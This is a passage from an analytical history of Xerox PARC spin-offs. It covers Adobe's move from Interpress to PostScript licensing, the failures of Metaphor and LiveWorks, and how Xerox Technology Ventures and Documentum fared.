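Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's point about incentives is also open to question. Xerox's office systems depended on Ethernet, which IBM's cabling threatened to make obsolete. A way to run Ethernet over IBM's wires would have protected those systems, even if IBM's customers were the first to buy the technology. Xerox also gained from SynOptics's growth as a shareholder, without having to run the business itself. It joined the other investors in pressing for a stock-market flotation, which raised more than $20 million for SynOptics.

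## Adobe: a page description language Xerox would not open

John Warnock and Charles Geschke left PARC in late 1982 to found Adobe Systems. Its first product, PostScript, is a language for describing pages to a printer. At PARC they had helped design a similar language, Interpress, and tried to persuade Xerox to publish it. Xerox had opened Ethernet to other manufacturers, but it kept Interpress proprietary.

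### What a page description language does

A laser printer builds a page from a grid of dots. At 300 dots to the inch, a sheet of 8.5 by 11 inches has about 8.4 million of them (2,550 × 3,300), and storing them all takes about a megabyte of memory. A typesetting machine that prints 1,000 dots to the inch needs eleven times as many dots. If a computer worked out every dot itself, it would have to start again for each kind of printer.

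With a page description language, the computer sends the printer a description of the page, and a program in the printer, called an interpreter, turns it into dots. Early printer languages were little more than lists of fixed instructions, such as "start at this position", "write this line of text in this size" and "move down". Each device also had its own language and fonts, so programmers had to support each device separately.

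PostScript is a full programming language, so a page can include calculations and repeated steps. It describes letters and drawings as geometric shapes. To print a line of text at an angle or at twice the size, a program changes the coordinates and the interpreter recalculates the shapes. The same file can go to an office printer or a typesetter, and each prints it at its own full resolution.

Small letters were the hardest part. If the two upright strokes of an "n" should each be 3.5 dots wide, the printer may make one three dots wide and the other four, depending on where they fall on the grid, and the letter looks lopsided. At 1,000 dots to the inch, the strokes would be nearly 12 dots wide, and a difference of one dot would hardly show. Xerox's artists avoided the problem by adjusting the dots of every letter by hand, once for each size.

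Warnock explained Adobe's solution in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Warnock, part 1 of 2* (2017). The interpreter slightly stretched or shrank the outline of each letter so that its strokes, top and base lined up with the grid. It then filled in the outline and stored the dots for the next time the letter came up.

### From Interpress to PostScript

Xerox needed Interpress for the Star workstation. About a year before the Star was due to ship, its developers realised they had no way to print from it and asked Geschke's laboratory at PARC for help, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Adobe Systems* (2002). Warnock, Geschke, Butler Lampson, Robert Sproull and a few others designed the language, mostly by arguing with each other over email.

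Warnock wanted something close to a programming language. He and Martin Newell had already built one at PARC, called JaM (John and Martin), based on work at Evans & Sutherland, the computer graphics company that had previously employed Warnock. Lampson's side wanted each page to be independent, so that a printer could produce page 50 without processing the first 49. The team combined the two approaches. Interpress also had to use Xerox's hand-adjusted fonts, which came only in fixed sizes, although the rest of the language could rotate or enlarge anything. Warnock privately doubted that anyone would get it to work.

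Accounts differ on how much PostScript owed to Interpress. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom write that the technology in PostScript came from Interpress, and Daube (1986), in *CPDS, Interpress and PostScript*, also describes Interpress as a heavy influence. Warnock told the Computer History Museum's *Desktop Publishing Pioneer Meeting* (2017) that the two had nothing in common except their designers. *Laying the Foundation*, a chapter from a history of Adobe, describes PostScript as much closer to JaM than to Interpress.

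Warnock had a legal reason to stress the difference. Xerox's lawyers once told him that JaM was Xerox's property. He replied that someone from PARC had already taught it in a course at Stanford, and that Adobe had a licence from Evans & Sutherland for the language it was based on. The lawyers dropped the matter. But Daube traces Interpress partly to JaM as well, so the two languages probably had a common ancestor even if one did not come directly from the other.

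Adobe seems to meet Chesbrough's definition of a spin-off either way, since Warnock had developed JaM at PARC. The technical differences matter more when comparing business models. Adobe dropped the fixed-size fonts, and Warnock found his new way of drawing letters only after he had left Xerox. Some of Adobe's success therefore came from a better product, though it is hard to say how much. But PostScript lacked the independent pages that Lampson's side had wanted, which Warnock restored when he devised PDF in the early 1990s.

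### The argument with Robert Adams

Xerox's management liked Interpress and made it a standard within the company. Warnock and Geschke then wanted to publish it so that other manufacturers could make compatible products. According to Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, Warnock and Geschke argued about this for more than a year with Robert Adams, who ran Xerox's printing division and later its venture fund. Adams could not see how Xerox would make money if it "gave away" the font technology. Geschke thought that Xerox wanted an industry standard but also "wanted to control everything at the same time".

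In other interviews the founders put more weight on delay. Warnock told the Computer History Museum that Xerox refused to announce Interpress until all its printers could run it, which he and Geschke took to mean never. In an old recording broadcast by the radio station KENW (2021), Geschke said he asked when Xerox could start marketing Interpress and was told that Xerox took seven years to bring out a product. These memories are compatible with a dispute about revenue, but slow product development is a separate problem that a company can have under any business model. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom quote Geschke at some length and only paraphrase Adams, so they present the founders' side much more fully.

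Adams had a strong case. His division made its money from printers and their supplies and service, and Interpress tied the Star to those printers. If Xerox had published the language, it would have earned nothing from the language itself. It might have sold a few more printers, because owners of other computers could have used Interpress to print on them, but Star owners could then have bought their printers elsewhere. Canon was bringing out small laser printers that other firms could build into their own products, and an open Interpress would have helped those firms compete with Xerox.

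Xerox had had a better case for opening Ethernet than for opening Interpress. It needed help from Intel and Digital with Ethernet, but it already made the printers that Interpress was meant to drive.

Even Adobe's later royalties would have looked small to Xerox. The Los Angeles Times' *The Times 100* (1989) gives Adobe's 1988 revenue as $83.5 million, with about 80% coming from PostScript royalties. Those royalties, roughly $67 million, were less than 3% of Xerox's 1972 revenue. To collect them, Xerox would have had to supply its competitors, some of which might not have wanted to depend on Xerox for an essential part. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede that Adams was at least partly right, because Xerox's business model might never have benefited from an open standard.

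Adobe published the PostScript language but kept its method of drawing letters secret until 1989. The founders chose not to patent the method because a patent would have disclosed an idea that rivals could easily work around. Anyone could write an interpreter for the published language, but few could do it well. Donald Knuth, who created the typesetting system TeX, told the Computer History Museum that versions not authorised by Adobe were likely to have bugs. Geschke recalled that someone had once counted 70 developers trying to copy PostScript, and said that none had taken Adobe's business.

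Adams was therefore right that a free language would earn nothing by itself. Adobe made its money by publishing the language and charging for the software that ran it, an option that does not appear in the accounts of the argument at Xerox.

Xerox eventually published Interpress. The June 1983 edition of Xerox's *Interpress Electronic Printing Standard* was for internal use only. The April 1984 edition was public, but it granted no licence to Xerox's patents. An article in the Computer History Museum's PARC archive describes Xerox as committed to keeping the language open.

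This was 16 months after Warnock and Geschke started Adobe, but some months before any PostScript printer went on sale. Xerox might have done better if it had published Interpress in 1982. But publication was clearly not enough to make Interpress the industry standard, and in October 1986 Daube wrote that the full language was still not public.

### Adobe's first plans

In early 1982 Warnock flew to Salt Lake City to ask David Evans, his former thesis adviser and employer, how to start a company. Evans introduced the founders to William Hambrecht, a venture capitalist. They told him they wanted to open a series of print shops, where businesses would drop off computer files and collect the printed pages. Hambrecht talked them out of it and hired a consultant to help them write another plan. When they left Xerox, he gave them $50,000 of his own money, and his firm later invested $2.5 million,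 according to *Laying the Foundation*.

The new plan was to sell complete publishing systems to large companies that did a lot of their own printing, such as Boeing. Each system would have a workstation, a laser printer for drafts, a typesetter for final copies, and Adobe's software. Geschke later called it a turnkey system. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom point out that Adobe would have needed a direct sales force and a field service network much like the ones Xerox had for its copiers.

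| | Xerox's Star | Adobe's plan in late 1982 | Adobe by 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Workstations, network, printers and software as one system | Workstations, printers and software as one system | PostScript software and fonts |
| Main customers | Large American companies | Large companies that did their own publishing | Makers of printers, typesetters and computers |
| Sales and service to users | Xerox's own staff | Adobe's own staff | The manufacturers that took licences |
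| Main income | Sale or rental of equipment | Sale of systems | Royalties |

Adobe's plan was a little less self-contained than Xerox's. The founders were using workstations from Sun Microsystems, a new company, and Warnock remembered that they meant to buy printers and drive them with their own software. But at least six other start-ups were trying much the same thing.

### Bell, Jobs and the change to licensing

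By March 1983 Adobe had a prototype PostScript printer. Word got around, and one of the people who called was Gordon Bell of Digital, who had helped to make Ethernet a standard and had taught Geschke in graduate school. Digital had workstations and printers but had struggled for years with the software that connected them. Bell asked whether Adobe would license PostScript. *Laying the Foundation* reports that the founders refused because they still intended to sell computers and did not want to give up their advantage in fonts. Geschke also remembered Bell advising them not to build the whole system.

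Steve Jobs, Apple's chairman, called Adobe in mid-1983, according to Tech Insider's *Information Processing*. He had heard about the company from Bob Belleville, who had moved from Xerox to Apple. Apple was preparing to launch the Macintosh, whose only printer produced 72 dots to the inch, and Jobs knew that businesses would not accept output that rough. He offered to buy Adobe for $5 million, but the founders had only just left Xerox and turned him down.

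Jobs did not want Adobe's hardware. In Geschke's account, Jobs asked to buy just the software, and Adobe said no. He later came back and asked for a licence, and Adobe agreed. Geschke told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom that the business plan took shape this way and "wasn't there in the beginning."

The Macintosh was not powerful enough to drive the printer properly, so Jobs proposed putting a more powerful computer inside the printer. Apple and Adobe signed a contract in late 1983, and Apple invested $2.5 million and paid an advance on royalties. Adobe had 13 employees and took in $83,000 that year, so Apple's investment was about 30 times Adobe's revenue.

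The contract left Apple with most of the commercial risk. Its LaserWriter printer cost about $7,000 to make, largely because of the memory it needed, and Jobs planned to sell it at that price. Apple's marketing staff thought this was crazy. Jobs expected memory to get cheaper and went ahead, and Warnock recalled that memory prices halved two weeks before the printer shipped. Under its original plan, Adobe would have had to take such risks with its own money.

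Licensing also let Adobe work with companies it might otherwise have competed against. Linotype, a maker of typesetting machines, agreed to license its Times Roman and Helvetica fonts and to use PostScript. This broke with custom, since typesetter companies normally sold fonts that worked only on their own machines. A designer could now check a page on a LaserWriter and then print the same file on a Linotype machine.

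The first PostScript printer came from a smaller company, QMS, in late 1984, and Apple announced the LaserWriter in January 1985. PageMaker, a page layout program from Aldus, gave Macintosh owners a good reason to buy the LaserWriter. Microsoft was also quick to support PostScript in its programs. As more software used PostScript, printer makers had more reason to license it, and their printers made it more useful to software companies. IBM signed a contract in 1986, and Hewlett-Packard later took a licence too, although it had its own, simpler printer language.

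Adobe's revenue rose from $2.5 million in 1984 to $83.5 million in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times. Apple accounted for a quarter of Adobe's sales and owned 17% of the company. In September 1989 Apple and Microsoft, unhappy that Adobe kept its font method secret, announced that they would replace PostScript and introduce their own font technology. Adobe responded by promising to publish its font specification, and within about six months it was selling software that displayed its fonts well on screen. Microsoft took about three years to catch up, Geschke told the Computer History Museum.

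### Did the founders have to leave?

There is good evidence that Xerox refused to open Interpress when its designers asked. Warnock and Geschke both said so in interviews over many years, and the restricted edition of June 1983 confirms that the language was still private six months after they left. But Adobe later did more than publish a page description language. It also charged other printer makers for software and fonts. Warnock and Geschke could hardly have proposed that business to Xerox, because they had not thought of it yet, and Xerox probably never considered it.

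The evidence that leaving Xerox led the founders to the new model is weaker. For at least the first few months they followed a plan much like Xerox's, and they turned down Bell's request and Jobs's first request. Other start-ups were just as independent but stayed with complete systems. Bernard Peuto, who interviewed the founders at the Computer History Museum in 2002, had been with one of these unsuccessful competitors.

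Leaving Xerox probably made it easier for Adobe's founders to say yes to Jobs. Adobe had no printer sales to protect and very little income, and its founders could change the plan themselves. If PostScript had still belonged to Xerox, Jobs would have been asking Adams's division to help a competitor sell printers. Xerox might have agreed for a high enough royalty, but nobody asked.

Bell and Jobs could see the value of separate printing software because each had computers to sell but no good way to print from them. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom likewise attribute Adobe's change of direction to its dealings with potential customers and to the founders' strong connections with the people who would use their technology. Some of those connections came from Xerox, including Belleville, who told Jobs about the founders.

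## Metaphor and LiveWorks: two ventures that kept their first business model

Adobe's founders left Xerox with a plan much like Xerox's and dropped it after Steve Jobs asked for only their software. David Liddle and Donald Massaro also left in 1982, but their company, Metaphor Computer Systems, kept selling complete systems for most of its life. LiveWorks, which Xerox set up in 1992 to sell an electronic whiteboard, also kept its first business model. IBM bought Metaphor for less than its investors had put in, and LiveWorks closed after losing tens of millions of dollars. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom use the two ventures to argue that, besides leaving its parent, a new company must look for a business model that suits its technology.

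### Why Liddle and Massaro left Xerox

Massaro ran Xerox's office systems business, and Liddle had led the development of the Star workstation under him. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Liddle* (2020), Liddle gave two reasons for leaving. Xerox was moving their salespeople into its general sales force, where he and Massaro would have no say over training or priorities. He also wanted to extend the Star's design into data management, but Xerox did not want to go further into computers.

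Metaphor's founders first proposed a partnership with Xerox, in which Metaphor would resell the Star with different software while designing a new workstation for both companies. David Kearns sent them to Xerox's venture investment arm, whose staff thought they wanted too much money and doubted that the market was good. Metaphor resembled Xerox partly because its founders had planned to start with Xerox's own product.

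Metaphor's founders had little trouble finding money outside Xerox. Massaro had earned large returns for several venture capitalists at his previous company, the disk-drive maker Shugart. One of them was William Hambrecht, who also backed Adobe.

### Database queries without a programmer

In the early 1980s, large companies usually kept their sales records on mainframes. A marketing manager who wanted to know how a price change had affected sales in each region had to ask a programmer to write a report, and then wait. Metaphor's software let the manager do this alone by choosing items of data on the screen with a mouse. The software turned the choices into a database query, and the results could go straight into a spreadsheet and then into a chart or a written report. The manager could also save the sequence of steps as an icon and run it again the next month.

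The workstation had a screen, memory and a processor, but no disk. It used Ethernet to reach shared servers, which stored the files, ran the databases and connected to the company's IBM mainframe. Liddle wanted to keep expensive parts off the desk so that each additional user would cost less.

Metaphor designed both hardware and software and sold them together through its own sales force. The Computer History Museum describes Metaphor's product as a workstation similar to the Star but aimed at a different use.

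### Liddle's defence and the comparison with Adobe

Liddle disagreed that Metaphor had chosen the wrong business model. He told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom in 1999 that there had been no standards to build on and no packaged software, so "the only choice was to do the entire system". Shops could not have sold such a product either, because customers needed a salesperson who understood it.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom found this plausible but pointed to Adobe. When Warnock and Geschke left PARC, there was no standard for printer fonts and no obvious way to sell them. Adobe had also planned to build a complete system. Warnock said that "Metaphor took the Xerox business model with them."

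Liddle's case is strongest on the sales force. Tech Monitor's *IBM hides Metaphor’s Data Interpretation System light under a bushel* describes a study based on interviews with nine customers, all makers of packaged consumer goods. Those that had used the system for two years claimed $8.7 million in extra profit, or 0.6% of sales and more than three times what they had spent on the system. If these figures are averages for one company, a typical customer had sales of about $1.45 billion ($8.7 million ÷ 0.006) and had spent less than $2.9 million on the system. An order of that size can easily pay for a salesperson's time.

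Xerox had more trouble with cheaper products. It later sold a simplified Star with a printer, the Documenter, for about $10,000. Liddle told the Computer History Museum that the price was too low to pay for a Xerox sales representative, and that Xerox spent a couple of thousand dollars just to enter an order. Adobe avoided this problem because it needed only a few manufacturers as customers, and those manufacturers sold the printers. Metaphor had to persuade each large company separately.

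His argument about hardware is weaker. Adobe's founders were using Sun Microsystems workstations in late 1982, so Metaphor did not have to design its own, although Sun's might have cost too much. Xerox later moved the Star's software to Sun machines. Metaphor could also have sold a circuit board for the IBM PC, as 3Com did. Metaphor eventually made one, with its own processor and two megabytes of memory. But a PC still needed that board to run Metaphor's software in the late 1980s, which supports Liddle's view that 1982 was too early for a software company.

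Warnock's remark also makes Liddle sound more attached to Xerox's habits than he was. Liddle had argued for an open Ethernet at Xerox, and he knew how a company could rely on other manufacturers. He may have thought that nobody else was ready to make what Metaphor needed.

Adobe's founders had not looked very hard for another model either, since Gordon Bell and Jobs brought one to them. IBM was the obvious partner for Metaphor because IBM's mainframes stored the data that Metaphor's customers wanted. IBM also hoped to give office workers easier access to that data, but did not make a deal with Metaphor until 1988.

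### IBM and the late move to software

By 1988 Metaphor had raised $60 million in equity and had about 125 installations, according to Tech Monitor. IBM paid a reported $15 million for a stake in the company. Tech Monitor later put the stake at 10%, which would value Metaphor at $150 million, although IBM may have paid extra for access to the technology.

Metaphor had filed to go public in October 1987, but the stock market crashed that month. Its annual revenue had reached $39.7 million, well above 3Com's when 3Com went public in 1984. If Metaphor had gone public a few months earlier, its first investors might have made a good profit, and the company might count as a success for the business model that Chesbrough and Rosenbloom blame.

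Under the 1988 agreement, Metaphor rewrote its software for IBM's personal computers, and IBM sold that version while Metaphor went on selling its own systems. In 1990 the two companies formed Patriot Partners, a joint venture to develop software that would make programs easier to move between different types of computer. IBM would sell the result on its own machines, and Metaphor could sell it to other manufacturers. Metaphor also adapted its existing software for Compaq's computers. Liddle recalled that Metaphor handed over its shrinking hardware business to Flextronics about a year before IBM bought the rest of the company in 1991.

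Chesbrough and Rosenbloom write that Metaphor hardly modified its first business model. This is accurate for about six years, but by the time it was sold, Metaphor was largely a software company that relied on other firms' computers. Adobe had moved in the same direction several years earlier.

Metaphor's easy access to capital may have contributed to the delay. 3Com, with just over $3 million from its first two rounds, had to choose between minicomputers and PCs. Metaphor's investors put in $60 million, enough to keep a complete-systems company going for years. But designing a computer, an operating system and a set of programs was also expensive, so Metaphor may just as well have raised that much because its business model required it.

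Metaphor's investors lost money despite the change to software. IBM's purchase price was confidential, but Chesbrough and Rosenbloom learned that it was below the total capital invested in the company. If that total was still near $60 million, Metaphor had lost more than half of the value implied by IBM's 1988 investment.

After the sale, Metaphor kept looking for a better way to charge. Customers had been paying a flat fee for the network software plus $5,000 for each user's workstation software, so a department trying the system with five people paid the same network fee as one with a hundred. Haloid's executives had faced a similar problem when they tried to set one rent for small and large users of the 914 copier. Tech Monitor reports that Metaphor's new network fee started at $10,000 for up to ten users and rose with the number of users. Customers could also buy the workstation software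 in parts priced from $825 to $4,100.

In January 1994 Metaphor announced that it would lay off 20% of its roughly 400 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY* (1994). It closed that October. By then it had changed its hardware, sales channel and prices, so its first business model can hardly explain all of its later trouble. IBM had also by then put Patriot Partners aside in favour of joint ventures with Apple, and Tech Monitor reports that it offered jobs there to some of the staff. Metaphor's software might have done better under a more committed owner.

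### LiveWorks and the $35,000 whiteboard

LiveWorks sold the LiveBoard, a large screen that people wrote on with a wireless pen. Whatever they wrote also appeared on LiveBoards in other offices, where colleagues could add to it. PARC researchers had developed the board and used it to work with Xerox staff elsewhere.

The LiveBoard 3, released in 1994, had a 67-inch screen in a cabinet six and a half feet tall. It contained a personal computer running Windows, so a group could open a spreadsheet on the screen and write over it. A modem connected the board to others over the telephone, and a meeting could include up to 31 boards. Pen-Based Computing's *LiveWorks Enhances Whiteboard Pen Computing* (1994) gives the price as $34,900, 30% less than the previous version, which must therefore have cost nearly $50,000.

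One LiveBoard could improve a meeting in a single room, but the main attraction was working with people elsewhere, which required at least two. Two boards cost $69,800. According to Tech Monitor, when Xerox launched the LiveBoard 3 in Europe, it presented the board as a bargain compared with flying executives to meetings. If a trip cost $2,000, a company would have had to avoid about 35 trips to recover the price of two boards. It also had to pay before it knew whether its staff would stop travelling, the kind of risk Haloid's customers had avoided by leasing copiers cheaply.

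LiveWorks also had high manufacturing costs, and Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that it made no profit on its sales. Its first customers were other parts of Xerox. It then tried to sell through Xerox's sales force, with poor results, and never built a network of outside partners. Revenue peaked at just over $14 million.

That revenue would have paid for about 400 boards at $34,900 each. The estimate roughly fits the Computer History Museum's *Liveboard interactive video display*, which puts total sales at more than 2,000 by 2000. Xerox had a general sales force of 4,000 in 1985. If it was still about that size, LiveWorks sold one board for every ten salespeople in its best year, so few of them would have had a good reason to learn to sell it. Liddle had seen something similar with the Star, which Xerox assigned to salespeople from other product lines after a week of training.

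LiveWorks did change the product. THE Journal's *Whiteboard Links to PCs Around World* (1996) reports that by January 1996 the LiveBoard could connect to ordinary PCs as well as other boards. A customer could now start with one board and let colleagues join from their desks, which halved the cost of trying it. But LiveWorks did not explore licensing the technology to other manufacturers until shortly before it closed in 1997.

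### Mark Myers's admission and the missing witnesses

Mark Myers, then Xerox's chief technical officer, admitted that he and his colleagues had expected to settle the business concept only after the product was on sale. They were sure a market existed but could not work out how to make money from it. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom take this as evidence that LiveWorks never had a workable business model.

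Starting without a settled business model was not unusual among the successful ventures. SynOptics and Adobe both changed their plans after leaving Xerox. Adobe signed its contract with Apple before it sold any printer software to the public, so it made its main change while still small. LiveWorks, by contrast, was already paying for expensive manufacturing when it began to look for alternatives, and each year of delay cost it more.

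Myers's admission could also mean that no good business model existed. He and his colleagues had assumed that there was a market, but perhaps too few companies wanted a linked whiteboard at a price that covered its cost.

Xerox and three of the outside managers who had worked at LiveWorks settled a lawsuit, and Chesbrough says the settlement terms kept some facts about the venture's failure from him. He also left out anything a second person could not confirm. His account may therefore omit what these managers tried, which of their proposals Xerox refused, and why they and Xerox went to court.

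LiveWorks is a poor test of whether leaving Xerox was enough to produce a new business model, because it was still a Xerox subsidiary, its manager had been a Xerox technologist, and it relied on Xerox's salespeople. Metaphor is a much better test because it had outside investors and no copier business to protect. Its founders were free to choose another model, yet for its first six years the company sold computers much as Xerox did.

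### Weak business model or weak demand?

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom blame both failures on the business models and think the technologies were as promising as those of the successful spin-offs. Their evidence for the LiveBoard's promise is that people who saw it working found it exciting, but this doesn't show that those people would have paid $35,000 for one.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's choice of cases does not help to settle the matter. They selected six spin-offs to show a variety of business models, and included Metaphor and LiveWorks partly because neither had changed its model much. The other four changed their models or started with a different one, and all four did well. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom did not intend the six to represent all thirty-five spin-offs, and they acknowledge that some others failed with new models. They also warn against circular reasoning. If the best sign of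 a good business model is a successful company, a company's failure cannot by itself show that its model was bad.

Other kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If the business model was at fault | If few people wanted the product | Metaphor | LiveWorks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use after purchase | Customers use it heavily and order more | It sits idle | Nine customers reported good returns | Unknown |
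| Response to lower prices | Sales rise sharply | Sales barely change | New prices under IBM, then layoffs | 30% price cut in 1994, effect unknown |
| The same technology sold in another way | It sells well | It still sells poorly | Weak results as a software company | No known licensee |
| Reasons for lost sales | Price, or having to buy new equipment | No need for it | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence suggests that Metaphor's product was useful but had a small market. The nine customers' reports are encouraging, but Metaphor released them to promote its product, and they could not include companies that had given up on the system within two years. IBM's investment in Metaphor and later purchase of it are better evidence of demand, because IBM was spending its own money. Liddle thought IBM wanted Metaphor for its many important customers, and because Microsoft might otherwise have bought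 it. Even so, the system cost a typical customer millions of dollars, so it could appeal only to large companies. Cheaper software for ordinary PCs might have reached many more companies, but those PCs were not powerful enough until late in Metaphor's life.

Much less is known about demand for the LiveBoard. Yearly sales figures would help, because LiveWorks needed to sell 43% more boards after the 1994 price cut to keep its revenue the same (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). Records from the first customers would be more useful. Xerox's own offices had LiveBoards early and had many colleagues in other cities to use them with. If those offices kept using the boards after the novelty wore off and asked for more, the price and the sales force are the likelier causes of failure. If the boards ended up as ordinary whiteboards, a new business model would probably not have saved LiveWorks.

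## Documentum and Xerox's own venture fund

LiveWorks failed as a Xerox subsidiary, but Documentum, a software company that also began with Xerox's money and used Xerox's sales force, had a market value of more than $300 million when it went public in February 1996. Documentum came out of Xerox Technology Ventures (XTV), a $30 million fund for building companies on Xerox's own research. Xerox closed the fund in 1996.

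### Four ways of dealing with departures

Chesbrough describes four stages in how Xerox treated companies that left with its technology. At first it mostly left them alone. Metcalfe left in 1979, soon obtained his $1,000 licence, and gave Xerox no shares in 3Com.

By the mid-1980s Xerox's managers were making deals case by case. Xerox took shares in SynOptics and let another spin-off, Komag, take its laboratory equipment and pay something for it later. Xerox co-owned SDL, a laser-diode company, with Spectra Physics. Two people involved in that deal later disagreed about whether Xerox had to put in another $1 million.

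The third stage was XTV, which replaced these one-off deals with standard terms. The fourth began in 1996, when Xerox New Enterprises (XNE) took over from XTV. Xerox then kept only the ventures that fit its overall strategy. Chesbrough's main criticism is that Xerox used spin-offs to leave fields it considered marginal, and so lost the chance to profit from its research in them.

*The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) traces the fund to two events in 1988. Senior managers had just been through long and painful negotiations over ParcPlace, a spin-off that sold a programming language developed at PARC in the 1970s. Then Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander published *Fumbling the Future*, a book about Xerox's failure to profit from the personal computer. According to Tech Monitor, David Kearns walked into Robert Adams's office with a copy and told him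 to make sure it did not happen again.

Kearns set up a task force that included Adams, the executive who had refused to open Interpress. The task force first reviewed Xerox's record as an investor. The company had been buying shares in young firms since the early 1970s, and a $1 million investment in Apple eventually grew to $50 million. But it had made these investments without any regular system, and two funds it started in the early 1980s did poorly, largely because managers could not agree on what to buy.

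To stop technology from "leaking out of the company", as Adams put it, the task force considered suing people who left with Xerox's inventions or investing in their companies. Kearns chose to invest. Californian courts gave employers little help in stopping staff from joining or starting competitors, and a reputation for lawsuits might have put off the best researchers.

### How XTV worked

XTV was a form of corporate venture capital, in which an established company invests in new ones. Adams and his colleagues modelled it on an independent venture fund, in which outside investors supply most of the money and the managing partners usually keep about 20% of the profit. Xerox was XTV's only investor, and XTV's three partners would also receive 20% of the gains. Kearns considered asking an established venture capital firm to help run the fund, but decided that this would make it too formal.

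The partners could spend up to $2 million at a time without approval, but larger amounts needed the consent of a board made up of Xerox's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief patent lawyer. They could sell or close a company as they saw fit. Their agreement was meant to last ten years, although Xerox could end it after five under certain conditions. It set them the single goal of earning the highest possible return. Earlier corporate funds had often tried both to make money and to keep their parents informed about new technology, and the partners thought that mixing these goals had ruined many of those funds.

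Each venture was a separate legal company with its own board. XTV usually hired the chief executive from outside, because it doubted that a large corporation had people who knew how to manage a start-up's finances. Xerox's lawyers wanted to give employees "phantom stock", a bonus linked to the growth of their unit. XTV insisted on options to buy real shares, which were normal in Silicon Valley and easier to explain to later investors.

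Xerox began with 80% of each company, and the company's engineers and manager received the rest. XTV then wanted outside investors to buy in, so that Xerox would eventually hold between 20% and 50%. This also had an accounting advantage, since Xerox did not have to include a company in its own balance sheet if it owned less than half when the company went public.

The ventures could also ignore some of Xerox's rules for its products. Xerox designed its copiers so that people could use and repair them in almost any country, and it wrote manuals in many languages. But an XTV company could sell to a few demanding customers who cared more about performance. It could also sell inexpensive products, whereas Adams said Xerox's sales force, which was used to machines costing tens of thousands of dollars, would scoff at a $1,000 item.

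After about three years XTV had formed 14 companies. Eleven were still running, two had closed, and Xerox had taken one back. ChannelBind, which made a machine for binding small numbers of pages, had $5 million in sales in 1991, its second year. It got help from Xerox's overseas marketing companies and a place on Xerox's stand at trade shows.

### What the fund earned

Gompers and Lerner estimate that XTV's $30 million produced capital gains of $219 million. Their estimate is cautious because it assumes that Xerox sold its shares as soon as a company went public, although prices later rose a good deal, and values the investments Xerox still held at a quarter less than it had paid. Under the agreement, Xerox should have received at least $175 million (80% of $219 million) and the three partners at least $44 million, or nearly $15 million each if they shared it equally.

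Chesbrough instead treats the $219 million as what Xerox kept after paying the partners. The total gain would then be about $274 million ($219 million ÷ 0.8), of which the partners received $55 million. Adams claimed that Xerox had made $300 million, which would raise the partners' share to $75 million. Both readings of the $219 million are based on Lerner's calculations, so his own account of the figure is probably more reliable.

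The fund's internal rate of return, after the partners' share, was at least 56% a year. This is the constant rate at which Xerox's investment would have had to grow to produce what it got back, given the date of each payment. Independent venture funds begun in 1989 returned an average of 13.7%, and a fund in the top quarter made 20.4%. Over five years, $1 million would grow to about $9.2 million at 56% and $1.9 million at 13.7%.

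Documentum probably supplied nearly half of XTV's gains. Xerox owned a little over 30% of the company when it went public, a stake worth about $100 million. Venture funds often depend on one or two big successes, so this does not make XTV's record a fluke. Without Documentum, XTV would still have made over $100 million on a $30 million fund.

XTV had an advantage over independent funds because Xerox had already paid for much of the research behind its ventures. The 56% is the return on only the last $30 million, which moved technologies from the laboratory into companies. The return would be much lower if it were calculated on everything Xerox had spent to develop those technologies.

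The calculation also omits any effect on the rest of Xerox. Some observers said the rivalry with XTV was useful because the company's regular divisions began to back riskier projects, for fear that XTV would take them and succeed.

### Documentum and the equipment customers already owned

Documentum's founders, Howard Shao and John Newton, had been engineering executives at Ingres, a database company, not researchers at Xerox. XTV invited them to spend six months at PARC. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say the two men came to look for promising technologies of any kind, but Gompers and Lerner say XTV had already chosen document management and recruited them to lead the work.

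Large organisations had trouble keeping track of their documents. A drug company reporting a clinical trial to the American regulator, for example, had to coordinate a huge number of them, and mistakes and delays were expensive. Xerox knew about the problem from Express, a detailed study of its customers' needs. It had worked on document management for over a decade and written several business plans of more than 300 pages each, but had never shipped a product.

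After reading the plans, Shao concluded that Xerox understood the technical problem but had designed the wrong solution. According to Gompers and Lerner, the plans called for software that ran on mainframes, when many organisations were replacing mainframes with networks of personal computers. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom blame PARC's attachment to Xerox's own hardware designs, which did not work with the equipment customers had.

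During the six months, Shao and Newton studied competing software and spent much of their time at customers' offices, where they asked what problems people had with their documents and noted which computers and programs those people used. The founders then designed a product that would run on those machines, so customers would not have to buy a whole new system. This meant giving up all of PARC's document-management code and writing the program from scratch.

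Documentum started in January 1990. XTV kept paying for its development during the Gulf War, when venture capitalists and the stock market had largely stopped financing new technology companies. This funding helped Documentum get well ahead of its rivals. It relied heavily on Xerox's sales channels at first, then built its own as well. Once customers had organised their documents with its software, they tended to stay.

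Estimates of Documentum's value when it went public differ slightly. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom give $323 million at the end of the first day of trading, while Gompers and Lerner give $351 million. They may have counted the shares differently, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

Documentum kept more of Xerox's business model than 3Com or Adobe did. It sold to large companies, and Xerox's salespeople worked well for it, though they had failed with the LiveBoard, a $35,000 whiteboard. It probably helped that Documentum addressed a problem customers had already described to Xerox, while the LiveBoard's customers first had to decide that they wanted to hold meetings in a new way. Price does not explain the difference, because the salespeople were used to sales like the LiveBoard.

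Xerox's business model had hurt the Star by requiring customers to buy a complete system from Xerox. Documentum changed that part of the model and let its customers keep the equipment they had. The case therefore fits the argument that Xerox's habits held the product back more than its technology did.

The Documentum case is less helpful for judging whether such a company has to leave its parent. Xerox supplied Documentum's money, early sales force and knowledge of customers, and still owned a large part of it six years later. But two outsiders ran it, and they had spent their careers selling software to companies with many kinds of computer and had no Xerox habits to break. They were also good engineers in the relevant field, and their skill might have produced a successful product under several business models.

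### XSoft, the rival inside Xerox

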